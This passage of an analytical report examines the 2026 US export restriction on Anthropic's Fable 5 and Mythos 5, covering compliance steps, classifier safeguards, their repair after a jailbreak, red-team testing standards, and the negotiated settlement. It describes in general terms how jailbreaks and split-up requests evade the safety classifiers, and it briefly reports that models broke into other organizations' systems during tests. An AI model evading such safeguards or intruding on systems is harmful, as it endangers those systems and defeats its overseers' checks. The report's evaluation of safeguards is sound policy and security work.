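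Lutnick addressed his letter to Anthropic and not to its customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig nonetheless warns that a company with a restricted model inside its own products may need controls of its own. Its advice amounts to the following steps:

1. Find every direct and indirect call to the model. A search for the identifier finds the obvious ones, but the company must also check automated agents, settings that select the newest model, and products bought from other vendors.
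2. Find out which foreign employees, contractors and affiliates can reach the model through those calls.
3. Disable or reroute the calls, and ask vendors whether they might continue sending requests to the suspended model.
4. Record when access stopped and which model replaced it.
5. Check the substitute against internal policies, promises to customers, limits on data handling, and any rules for the company's industry.

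Companies can easily skip the last step when the substitute comes from the same developer, but that developer's models can have different terms. For example, Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described this as a policy change that had real downsides with customers.

### An example: one coding tool in three countries

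Suppose a software company has 240 programmers in Chicago, 100 at a subsidiary in Toronto and 60 at another in Kraków. Its internal coding tool sends every proposed code change to Fable 5 through AWS and posts the model's comments where all 400 can read them. In Chicago, 30 programmers are on temporary work visas, and the other 210 are US citizens or permanent residents. Five of the Toronto programmers are US citizens.

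Anthropic and AWS see one account. Under the June 12 letter, only the 210 programmers in Chicago could have used the model without a license. The five Americans in Toronto would have needed one because, although they are not foreign persons, they work in a foreign destination for a foreign company. If the 210 had continued using the tool as before, the other 190 would still have read the model's comments.

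The tool stops working on Friday evening. An engineer searches the company's code for the model's identifier and finds two uses, the review tool and a nightly scan for security flaws. She misses a third because an outside vendor's testing product automatically selects the newest Claude model. The vendor confirms this on Monday. She points all three to Opus 4.8 and writes down the times.

The company then tests the substitute on 200 old changes that contain 40 known bugs. It had run the same test when it adopted Fable 5, which found 34 of the bugs. Opus 4.8 finds 29. The company decides this is good enough for routine changes but assigns a second human reviewer to code that handles passwords or payments.

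Other limits would have affected the company differently. A ban on users in China and Russia would have left all 400 programmers with access. An approved list would have kept or cut off access for the entire company, depending on whether the company was on it. A limit on cybersecurity tasks would probably have stopped the nightly scan but not the ordinary code review. An order about the weights would not have affected any of the programmers.

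When access returns, the company has to test the model again. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) confirmed on July 1 that the model was working on AWS but found that the available regions had changed.

### What customers lost

The harm from the shutdown is harder to measure than its length. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to "hundreds of millions of people", but the model had been public for three days, so that figure presumably includes everyone who could have used it. One customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the government on June 23, according to The Next Web (2026) and Mayer Brown.

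The best-known protest was a letter that more than a hundred cyber and technology executives, including some from Adobe, Zoom and Google, sent to Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross on June 14. They said the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" and that no real risk justified it. Fortune later counted more than 125 signatories, including the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief. Cyber Security News reported "more than 80", which is probably an earlier count.

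Their complaint applies best to Mythos 5. Opus 4.8 stayed online, and it had already been answering most cybersecurity requests sent to Fable 5. The Glasswing partners did lose a stronger tool, but they had used Mythos 5 for only three days, after up to two months with its predecessor, Mythos Preview. Anthropic said the order didn't affect its other models, so the partners may have been able to go back to Mythos Preview.

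Gloster argued that time mattered more than these comparisons suggest, because defenders have a limited period to fix their systems before attackers learn to use such models fully. That is plausible, and 18 days is a meaningful part of a period that may last only months. But no one has published a count of the flaws that went unfixed while the models were off. Not everyone in the industry rejected restrictions in principle. Josh Kamdjou, who runs the email security company Sublime Security, told Bloomberg Government that access to Mythos shouldn't necessarily be restricted yet, but that later models might be able to do serious harm.

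## Repairing the safeguards and testing the repair

Between the June 12 order and its withdrawal on June 30, Anthropic trained a new safety classifier to stop Fable 5 from doing what Amazon's researchers had gotten it to do. The repair probably closed the gap that Amazon reported. It is much harder to tell from outside whether it also made Fable 5 safer against people who try other methods.

### How the layers work together

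Anthropic doesn't expect any one safeguard to stop every attack, so it combines several, an approach it calls "defense in depth". It trained Fable 5 to decline dangerous requests. The classifiers check the traffic separately, so a user who gets around that training still has to get past them.

According to the system card Anthropic published at launch, the cyber safeguards check traffic in two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the numbers the model computes as it processes text, screens everything. It passes suspicious traffic to a second language model, which uses the probe's result to help decide whether to block the conversation. Presumably this saves computing power, because the slower check runs on only part of the traffic. Anthropic trained the classifiers on examples of forbidden exchanges, versions altered to resemble jailbreaks, and attacks from its own automated attackers.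 It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works with software tools, because these make widespread abuse possible.

The classifiers don't always act immediately. Anthropic ran Fable 5 on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in turning a known browser flaw into a working attack. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after 27 turns on average. By then the model may have done much of the work.

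Anthropic also looks for patterns of misuse after the fact. An attacker can split a job into requests that each look innocent, so Anthropic can detect the attack only from a record of the whole series. This is one reason it keeps customer data for 30 days, a policy some customers disliked. Later analysis can't undo an attack, but Anthropic can use it to find what its classifiers are missing.

At launch, Anthropic's own apps switched automatically to Claude Opus 4.8 after a block. API customers get a refusal with a reason unless they have set up a fallback. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* says that an app conversation stays on the Opus model after a switch until the user changes it back. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that somebody else wrote can trigger a block in a user's conversation.

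### The safety margin

In July, Anthropic published a list of what the cyber classifiers should and shouldn't block.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, evading antivirus software | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good users |
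| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analyzing logs | Allow; a block is usually a false alarm |

The two middle categories are hard to separate. A penetration tester, hired by a company to break into its systems and report the weaknesses, does much the same things as an attacker. Anthropic says the difference is who is doing the work and with what authorization, and a classifier reading a conversation can't reliably check either. Finding vulnerabilities is even harder to classify, because people may not know whether other models could find a flaw until someone has found it.

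Anthropic responds to this uncertainty with a safety margin, deliberately blocking many requests that are probably harmless. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because an attacker who gets slightly past the classifiers reaches the harmless requests inside the margin first and has to get much further to reach the dangerous ones.

Anthropic could set a wide margin partly because a programmer whom the classifiers stop by mistake usually still gets an answer from a good fallback model. But that answer may be worse. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that on *Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark of long tasks, the pass rate was 22.8 percent for tasks Fable 5 answered itself and 17.6 percent for those its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so the safeguards may not explain the whole gap. The overall pass rate was 22.0 percent.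 If that is a simple average over all tasks, the safeguards diverted about 15 percent of them, a much larger share than the fewer than 5 percent of sessions in Anthropic's early figures.

### The June repair

Anthropic says that the new classifier blocks the specific technique in the Amazon report in over 99 percent of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. CyberScoop gave the figure as 99.9 percent, or one unblocked attempt in every thousand, whereas Anthropic's wording could mean nearly ten.

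Anthropic also acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how much more often. If the Amazon finding was as minor as Anthropic says, the repair mostly stopped Fable 5 from doing something that was never very dangerous, and made it a worse tool for programmers. Officials who saw the first bypass as a warning of worse ones to come would value the repair more.

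The ExploitBench result is a good reason to be cautious about any such percentage. The original safeguards had flagged 99.3 percent of those runs, and Amazon's researchers still found a way past them within days of release. ExploitBench measures hacking skill and isn't designed to disguise its requests. An attacker looks for the phrasing or sequence of steps that the classifier handles badly, so a classifier can block nearly every copy of one technique and still miss a variation on it.

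Other techniques were already known or suspected. SecurityWeek reported on June 12 that Anthropic disputed a separate public claim of a jailbreak. More importantly, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Britain's counterpart to CAISI, had found a weakness before launch. Its red-teamers, experts who test systems by attacking them, needed only a few hours to get answers to individual questions about hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious task, but they could not reliably complete long tasks. The institute was still improving the attack when Fable 5 went on sale. Anthropic's announcement of the repair gives no figure for how well the new classifier performs against that attack.

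### The cost of a wider margin

A developer doesn't widen the margin until almost no harmful requests get through, because doing so would also block many harmless ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Widening the margin raises the share of harmful requests the developer catches from 95 to 99 percent and the share of harmless requests it blocks from 2 to 5 percent. The developer then catches 40 more harmful requests but blocks 29,970 more harmless ones.

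| Invented example | Narrower margin | Wider margin | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 950 | 990 | 40 more |
| Harmful requests missed | 50 | 10 | 40 fewer |
| Harmless requests blocked | 19,980 | 49,950 | 29,970 more |

For each extra harmful request it stops, the developer blocks about 749 more harmless ones. An official looking at the same table might point out that the number of misses has fallen by four fifths. Both are right, and whether the extra blocking is justified depends on how much harm a missed request could do. Blocking another 29,970 harmless requests is excessive if the 40 harmful ones stopped are for help with a small flaw that any scanner finds, but it is justified if one of the 40 would have helped shut down a hospital, especially if another model answers most of the blocked requests.

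The ratio also depends on how common harmful requests are. If 10,000 of the million requests were harmful instead of 1,000, the same change would stop 400 more harmful requests and block 29,700 more harmless ones, or about 74 harmless requests blocked for each additional harmful one stopped. Officials therefore need to know roughly how much misuse a model attracts before they ask for a wider margin, and they would have to get most of that information from the developer.

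The table treats each harmful request as a separate event, but an attacker whose request fails can rephrase it and try again. So a 99 percent catch rate doesn't mean that 99 percent of attackers fail. Harmless users also retry, so one person can produce several false alarms.

Widening the margin makes the same classifier trigger more readily. Developers can also retrain a classifier to distinguish harmful from harmless requests better, which can reduce both the harmless requests it blocks and the harmful ones it misses, but takes longer. For example, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked rather than delay it for weeks or months. It then spent several weeks rewriting the rules for what the biology classifier should catch, consulted outside experts, and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the August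 update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent in its tests. Anthropic also says it verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research questions, but the announcement doesn't give figures for how many of these the classifier missed before and after the update.

The June repair had to be done in under three weeks, with two products off the market, and that left little time for such refinement.

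### Later changes and findings

On September 1 Anthropic released Fable 5.1, which is better at hacking than its predecessor. The accompanying system card describes a wider safety margin but fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, before the June repair made false alarms more common.

The same system card says that Fable 5.1 lets every user look for vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic allowed this on a stronger model less than three months after the Amazon report had alarmed officials. The change supports Anthropic's claim that most of what the June repair blocked was low-risk. However, the help page still lists building exploits, such as the proof of concept in the Amazon report, among the requests that Fable 5 and 5.1 should hand to another model.

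False alarms on cybersecurity requests apparently remained a problem in the autumn. In a copy of the help page from October 16, Anthropic tells users to expect high fallback rates in cybersecurity work. It also charges for some blocked requests about biology, distillation and frontier AI development, even when the model has written nothing. Anthropic says these categories, which don't include cybersecurity, have the lowest false-alarm rates. Blocked cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8, while blocked biology requests now go to the newer Opus 5.

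FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak when it tested the repaired Fable 5 in July, and Anthropic wrote on September 1 that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak in Fable 5.1. These results are encouraging, but less severe jailbreaks may well exist. Anthropic has set up a program on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit cyber jailbreaks for review. Private reporting is sensible because it gives Anthropic time to close a gap before attackers learn of it, but it also makes a lack of public findings weaker evidence that the safeguards work.

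### What a sound test needs

A sound test of a repair needs access to the model and its safeguards, new attacks, a pass mark set in advance, and independent testers. The extensive tests of Fable 5 before its launch show how hard it is to meet all these conditions.

Testers need access to the exact system that the public will use. In the largest pre-launch exercise, a public competition with rewards for successful jailbreaks, participants made about 100,000 attempts over 1,000 hours, by Anthropic's estimate. They found no universal jailbreak and only two that worked on a single task. But they attacked Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, because Anthropic had not yet released Fable 5. They also had no API access, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks, and they couldn't rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic acknowledges these limits in the system card. A smaller private competition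 used Fable 5 itself and produced no successful jailbreak in 2,000 submissions.

Testers also need to know whether the model could do a task without its safeguards, or they may credit a classifier for a failure caused by the model's lack of ability. Anthropic therefore chose tasks that its older models could usually complete. Its automated attacker, which could restart and rewind, completed 73 percent of them with Opus 4.7, 57 percent with Opus 4.8 and 5 percent with Fable 5. This is strong evidence that Fable 5's safeguards were better than the earlier ones, though Anthropic designed both the attacker and the tasks.

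Safeguards also change between tests. Anthropic released its August biology update on its own apps first, with cloud resellers to follow. A useful test report therefore has to include the safeguard version and the platform as well as the model.

Testing the June repair only on prompts from the Amazon report would have shown little more than that the classifier had learned those prompts. Testers should write new attacks with the same aim, and people who haven't seen the training data should write some of them. Testers also need to try enough attacks. If 300 attacks drawn at random from a large collection all fail, testers can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the collection would succeed. That estimate doesn't cover methods missing from the collection.

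The closest thing to a pass mark in Anthropic's system card is an expectation that the classifiers would "hold up for several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". UK AISI got some harmful answers within hours and partly succeeded on longer tasks within days. Anthropic hadn't defined "hold up", so it is unclear whether the safeguards failed by that standard. A usable pass mark for the repair could have required that outside experts fail to get a working exploit for unfamiliar code in five days. It should also have limited false alarms on ordinary coding requests, because otherwise a developer could pass by blocking almost everything. China's filing rule has a similar limit on the share of acceptable questions that a model may refuse.

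Independent testers should be able to publish an unwelcome result. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes UK AISI's account of a universal jailbreak its experts found in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber question OpenAI had supplied for the test. A government body can therefore report that a safeguard failed without helping attackers repeat the method. Anthropic included UK AISI's findings on Fable 5 in its system card in the institute's own words, including a warning that the time the testers needed was not a measure of the safeguards' strength.

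Quartz (2026) reported Anthropic's statement that the US government, UK AISI and others had spent thousands of hours attacking the models before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. The statement is consistent with the system card, but Quartz's summary omits that UK AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak.

No standard for repaired safeguards can require them to stop every attack. UKTN (2025) reported in December that UK AISI had found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, although finding a universal jailbreak now took several hours, up from minutes earlier. A realistic standard is based on how much time and skill an attacker needs, and whether the developer is likely to notice before the attacker succeeds.

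### CAISI's verdict on the repair

Anthropic reported in its announcement that CAISI had judged both the old and new safeguards favorably. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. His post supports the claim that a review took place but includes no test results.

Anthropic apparently gave CAISI the access it needed to compare the two versions. In its announcement, Anthropic didn't say which attacks CAISI tried, how long the testing took or what result would have counted as a failure. The praise covers both the old and new safeguards, so it can't show how much the repair improved them. A useful public finding could have included only the number of new attacks, the share that succeeded against each version, and the change in false alarms.

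Still, the verdict deserves some weight, because CAISI belongs to the department that had restricted the model, and praise for the original safeguards was awkward for its superiors. CAISI could more easily have said that the old safeguards were weak and the new ones strong.

By then CAISI had limited freedom to give its own account. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, published on June 10, reported that officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented Executive Order 14409. Internal testing continued. The halt came before the dispute over Fable 5, so officials didn't impose it to hide the results of this test. But it left the company that most wanted a favorable verdict to announce the result.

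### Whether CAISI can do this work

CAISI began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. Lutnick renamed it in June 2025 but kept most of its work, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. It evaluates models, helps industry write voluntary standards, and makes voluntary testing agreements with developers. It therefore depends on developers to give it access to their models. Anthropic did so readily in June, when it needed a good result, and has since promised the government earlier access to future models.

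In November, Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* put the center's budget at $10 million a year, about one eighth of its British counterpart's. That is enough to pay for a single careful test, judging by what FAR.AI spent searching for universal jailbreaks, though FAR.AI's figure probably leaves out most of the cost of its experts. But the center has to cover several developers, frequent releases and risks from hacking to biological weapons. If two urgent cases arrived in the same month, it might have to delay one, which would keep a restricted model off the market for longer.

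CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the White House asked a former Anthropic researcher to resign after he had led CAISI for only days. Some officials thought the administration's feud with Anthropic was the reason, according to Hindustan Times. His successor resigned after a few months, and by November the head of CAISI's parent institute was also CAISI's acting director. A testing team can work well without a permanent director, but it has nobody with much standing to defend an inconvenient result.

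The most serious concern is who can influence the results. The Associated Press reported on November 8 that officials at the center, by then renamed CAISSI, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story relies on two unnamed former officials, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center. Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the center more attention and money. The center could gain funding and lose independence at the same time.

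The arrangement became known more than four months after CAISI tested the repair, so it is not evidence that anyone influenced that verdict. But even in June, CAISI and BIS answered to the same secretary, who had signed the order and would decide when to end it. CAISI could have faced pressure either to justify the restriction or to provide a reason for lifting it.

CAISI could meet the technical requirements of a sound test if developers gave it access and the government gave it more staff. For the test to be independent, the government would also have to change how it treats CAISI's findings. Officials could let CAISI set the pass mark before testing starts and publish a short result that leaves out the attack methods. Congress began asking in August why CAISI's publications had stopped, and the center had not resumed them as of the Associated Press report in November.

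## Negotiating the terms and lifting the restriction

After Anthropic repaired Fable 5, several agency heads had to accept the repair before the restriction could end. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also obtained promises about Anthropic's future models, then lifted the restriction in two letters, dated June 26 and June 30, 2026. The published parts of the letters describe these promises in very general terms, and Anthropic's own account of what it offered doesn't quite match that description.

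### What each side wanted

Before the order, senior officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to take Fable 5 down, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which cites Politico's reporting. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks wrote that officials had asked Dario Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that they reluctantly imposed the controls after he refused.

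Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* also reports that, according to a source close to Anthropic, officials had presented no details and the company never refused to fix anything. Both accounts could be roughly true. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that, in Sacks' version, Amodei said the jailbreak was not a serious risk, which officials may have heard as a refusal.

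The administration and Anthropic already distrusted each other. According to the White House's account in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the administration had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organization with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. So officials had export controls in mind before anyone reported a jailbreak.

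On June 12 the government wanted both models offline until Anthropic closed the gap. A US official later told Axios that Amodei phoned Lutnick that night after realizing the order would force a complete shutdown, and that Lutnick told him that was the goal. Anthropic wanted its models back online without accepting the government's reasoning.

According to Fortune (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, including those of other developers. The government nonetheless negotiated only with Anthropic.

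### What pressure each side could apply

The government could keep the models offline for as long as it liked, under threat of criminal penalties. The timing made this worse for Anthropic, which had recently filed for an initial public offering (IPO) and was trying to go public before OpenAI. Investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May. Bove points out that buyers of its shares would worry that the government could switch off its models at will.

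Semafor's *Anthropic’s conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* also describes the offering as a source of pressure during the talks. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) estimated a smaller effect, with the ban barely changing its central forecast but making very bad outcomes more likely. That added risk is still a good reason for a company about to sell shares to settle quickly.

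Anthropic could have challenged the order's weak legal basis, but a court might have taken months to rule. Its technical knowledge was more useful in the short term, because only Anthropic could repair the safeguards and show officials how they worked. It also had allies in security executives, who had asked Lutnick to lift the order, and European officials were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington, Semafor reported. Several news outlets attributed the government's reversal to such criticism and to fear of foreign competitors, but no official has given this as the reason, and The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026) rightly treats it as analysis.

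The full shutdown added to the pressure on both sides because it cost Anthropic revenue and made the government's order visible to every user. Reddie suggests it may also have served a political purpose for the company.

The security experts argued publicly that Anthropic's models were not uniquely good at finding flaws, which helped the case for lifting the order. But Anthropic had held back Mythos in April because of the model's exceptional abilities, and Semafor said the experts' argument put the company's reputation for caution at risk.

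### From deadlock to agreement

On Monday, June 15, Anthropic held talks with staff from CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director. Lutnick joined by phone from the G7 summit in France. According to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*, Commerce was willing to restore Fable 5 if Anthropic resolved the jailbreak concerns, but the two sides still disagreed about whether those concerns were valid.

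GMT8 Press (2026), in a short item that relies on unnamed sources, reports that by Thursday Anthropic's executives had sent Lutnick a proposal to cooperate more closely with the White House and fix security problems faster. If the report is right, at least some of the long-term promises began as an offer Anthropic made while both its models were offline.

Anthropic never conceded that the Amazon finding was serious, but it agreed to block the behavior. This allowed the parties to settle without deciding who was right.

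Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) gives the fullest account of the technical talks, much of it from one US official. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had already solved the problem and was only fine-tuning. CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) told the company that its changes weren't good enough, and it made more. Specialists from the Treasury and two White House offices also took part.

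The rejection is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report that CAISI found both the original and the repaired safeguards extraordinarily strong. CAISI may have considered the safeguards strong overall but still wanted this one gap closed more thoroughly.

Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder and its chief compute officer, became its main technical negotiator. He could go line by line with government specialists through how the models behaved under stress. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) cites people familiar with the talks as saying that Amodei took a hands-off role, which reduced friction. An Axios source denied that Amodei had ever stepped aside for somebody else. Lutnick addressed the June 12 letter to Amodei and both later letters to Brown.

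Commerce imposed the controls without a review by other agencies, but lifting them required the agreement of several. Anthropic had to satisfy CAISI and the NSA, and various agency heads then approved the changes one after another. When no single official can lift a restriction, a developer may have to answer a new objection from each agency. A government that restricts a model in an emergency should decide at the start who can end the restriction.

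### The June 26 letter

In the first letter, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. He exempted the organizations listed in the letter's Annex A from the license requirement, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Fable 5 stayed restricted.

Semafor reported that Annex A contained more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, but did not name them. Anthropic described them as cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. About 200 firms had access to Mythos earlier in June, according to Wingrove and Metz, so the government's list was probably shorter than Anthropic's own.

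Export controls never covered Americans using Mythos 5 in the United States, but Anthropic restored the model only to the approved organizations. The export license exemption therefore worked as a government list of permitted customers, both in the United States and abroad.

Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks", meaning the risk of the model reaching unintended users. He gave no details in the passages Axios published. He also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", so a bank that used Mythos 5 to check its systems could lose access again without having done anything wrong.

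The letter recorded one promise by Anthropic, to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for the "Covered Models" (Fable 5 and Mythos 5).

### The June 30 letter

Four days later Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models. He wrote that Anthropic had taken steps "in close coordination with the US government" to address the risks, Deccan Herald reported.

The promise about releases now extended to "Mythos, Fable, and future models", according to The Indian Express (2026), which quotes the letter via Reuters. The same letter allowed Fable 5 back on the market. There is no public evidence that officials made the broader promise a condition of Fable 5's return, but Anthropic had an obvious reason not to argue over the wording.

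Lutnick also added a new ground for restoring the controls. On June 26 he had reserved the right to adjust them if circumstances changed, but on June 30 he reserved the right to reimpose a license requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the letter, notes that he set no criteria for reimposing the requirement and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

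### Two lists of promises

Lutnick's letter contains three commitments. On the same day, Anthropic published four of its own in more detail. The two lists overlap, but nobody has published a text that both sides accept.

| Subject | What Lutnick says Anthropic agreed to | What Anthropic says it offered |
|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses in the models | Proactively detect and address security risks | Quickly investigate significant jailbreaks, and share new safeguards for independent testing |
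| Later releases | Work diligently with the government on protocols, standards and releases for present and future models | Give designated agencies early access to important new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help |
| Reporting | Inform the government of any malicious activity | Notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share threat reports before publication |
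| Research | Nothing specific | Dedicated teams and a significant amount of computing power for joint work |
| Other developers | Nothing specific | Help write a shared, voluntary standard for the industry |

The most important difference between the two texts concerns releases. Anthropic promised to let the government test a model before broad release, but did not promise to wait for approval. Working with the government "on releases" could mean only that, or it could give officials a say in the launch date. If officials test a future model, dislike the results and ask for a delay, each side can cite its own text to support its position.

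Anthropic also kept some discretion over which models it submits. It offered to submit those that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, while Lutnick's wording covers future models without that limit.

The reporting duties differ in a similar way. Taken literally, a promise to report "any" malicious activity would include every crude request for a computer virus, and officials would get more reports than they could handle. Anthropic's version covers only "significant" activity, which is more workable but lets Anthropic decide what to leave out.

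Anthropic wrote that its list of offers combined existing work with new proposals, and it had already been testing models with government partners for nearly two years. It didn't say which items were new, so readers can't tell how much it conceded in June.

Neither list addresses Lutnick's basis for the order, the risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models. A company reduces that risk mainly by checking who its customers are. The published terms do not require such checks, although reports of malicious activity might reveal some of these users afterwards. Spencer Fane writes that the specific terms remain undisclosed, so there may be a fuller agreement that covers this risk.

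### Testing the terms

A promise is easier to enforce if an outsider can tell whether the company has kept it. The published terms vary a good deal in how easily outsiders can check them.

| Term | Can anyone measure it? | Deadline | Who could verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect and address risks | No; there is no target for severity or failure rate | None | CAISI, by testing the models |
| Work on protocols and releases | Hardly; attending meetings might be enough | None | The officials at the meetings |
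| Report malicious activity | Partly; officials can count reports but not omissions | None | Mostly Anthropic, which sees the traffic |
| Early access | Yes | Before broad release, with no number of days | The agencies that get access |
| Notify officials of jailbreaks | Partly; "significant" has no definition | "Quickly" | Researchers who reported a jailbreak |
| Staff and computing power | Only if the parties agree on an amount | None | The agencies that use them |
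| A common standard | Yes, once somebody publishes it | None | Anyone |

Most entries in the "who could verify it" column are inferences, because neither side has publicly named a verifier. The clearest promise is early access, which Anthropic drafted. Lutnick's first term is the weakest, because Anthropic could claim to be detecting risks "proactively" however many it missed. Reddie lists how much diligence a developer owes as one of the questions that current rules leave unresolved.

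None of these published terms has an end date, so it is unclear how long Anthropic must give the government early access, or whether it can decide for itself when the arrangement ends.

The only stated consequence of a breach is that Commerce may reconsider. This adds little to the department's legal power, because BIS could always send another letter. A breach may not even justify a new letter, which would legally require a new finding of risk. Failing to deliver computing power for joint research, for example, wouldn't show that the models might reach foreign military intelligence. Still, Anthropic took its models down within hours last time, so the threat of another letter is probably enough to make it comply.

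The consequence is also too severe for most breaches. If Anthropic reports an incident a week late, officials can only complain or cut off the world's access to a product. They will usually complain, and a developer that knows this has less reason to report on time.

### Performance since July

Lutnick told an interviewer on September 1 that Anthropic had "done what we asked" and that the administration trusted the company, according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). He didn't explain what officials had checked.

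The verdict may also partly reflect improved relations between the government and the company. That week Lutnick introduced Brown to a room of G20 ministers, and Brown praised a post by President Trump in favor of data centers. Both gestures may have been sincere, but a minister who is publicly repairing relations with a company is unlikely to mention any late reports.

Other evidence is indirect. The work on an industry standard has produced the two draft severity scales, and Anthropic has opened its channel for jailbreak reports. Anthropic also released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without a repeat of the June order. That is consistent with officials having seen the models in advance, but doesn't prove it.

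A difficult case for the promise to report problems arose almost immediately. In late July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into other organizations' systems during tests. Whether this was "malicious activity" is debatable, since no customer had set out to attack anyone, but it was surely a security risk associated with the models. Commerce did not publicly treat it as a breach of the terms, and Lutnick gave his favorable verdict about a month later. The terms should have specified whether the promise covered accidents in testing.

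Anthropic warned investors in its IPO prospectus that the government could take similar action again, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The settlement also didn't bind the rest of the government. The Pentagon was still defending its supply-chain designation of Anthropic in court in November, more than two months after Lutnick declared the company trustworthy.

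### The key-recovery bargain of 1996

The Commerce Department had previously traded export permission for promises about future products when it regulated encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Longer keys take longer to guess. In the mid-1990s, American companies could easily export mass-market products with keys of up to 40 bits, but they generally needed individual licenses for products with longer keys. Law enforcement and intelligence agencies feared losing the ability to read intercepted messages.

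In October 1996 the Clinton administration offered to let companies export encryption products with 56-bit keys if they promised to develop "key-recovery" products. A 56-bit key has about 65,000 times as many possible values as a 40-bit key. In a key-recovery product, a third party holds the user's key or can reconstruct it, so police with legal authority can read the data.

The department published the rules that December, and any company could apply. A company submitted its product for a one-time review, along with a plan, with steps and dates, for building and selling key-recovery products. The department granted permission for six months at a time and renewed it only if the company had made enough progress. After two years, exports of new 56-bit products without key recovery were supposed to stop.

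This was a much better bargain by the standards applied to Anthropic's promises above. It had milestones, a verifier, an end date and a proportionate penalty, since a company that fell behind only lost its next renewal. Dozens of companies filed plans. But the government dropped the requirement before the two years were up, announcing in September 1998 that companies could export 56-bit products to most of the world after a review, without a key-recovery plan. In January 2000 it removed most of the remaining limits on commercial encryption.

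The policy failed because companies had promised to build key recovery into their products. Few customers wanted a product with a spare key for the authorities, especially those of another country, and foreign competitors sold strong encryption without one. Most allied governments declined to adopt key recovery. In 1997, eleven cryptographers and computer scientists warned that storing so many keys would be expensive and would create new targets for thieves. One of them, Bruce Schneier, also signed the June 2026 letter to Lutnick.

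The concession also lost its value. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, broke a 56-bit key in under three days with a machine that cost less than $250,000. By then, companies wanted permission to export stronger encryption.

Anthropic's promises are less burdensome, because early testing doesn't require it to weaken a product that customers use. But a wider safety margin makes Fable 5 less useful to programmers, and customers who dislike it can switch to a foreign or open-weight model, as encryption buyers could. The speed of change is an even closer parallel with encryption. A promise tied to the abilities of Mythos 5 could be outdated within a year if cheaper models catch up, so a settlement needs a date on which both sides must review it.

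### Elements of a well-drafted settlement

A model's return should depend on fixing the fault that caused the restriction, not on promises about later cooperation. If officials can keep a repaired model restricted until its developer also offers computing power or access to future products, they have a reason to keep the restriction longer than safety requires. The June 30 letter covers both the model's return and later cooperation, which makes it hard to dismiss the suspicion that this happened, though the letter doesn't prove it.

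The document itself should contain:

1. The risk that the restriction addresses, and how each term reduces it.
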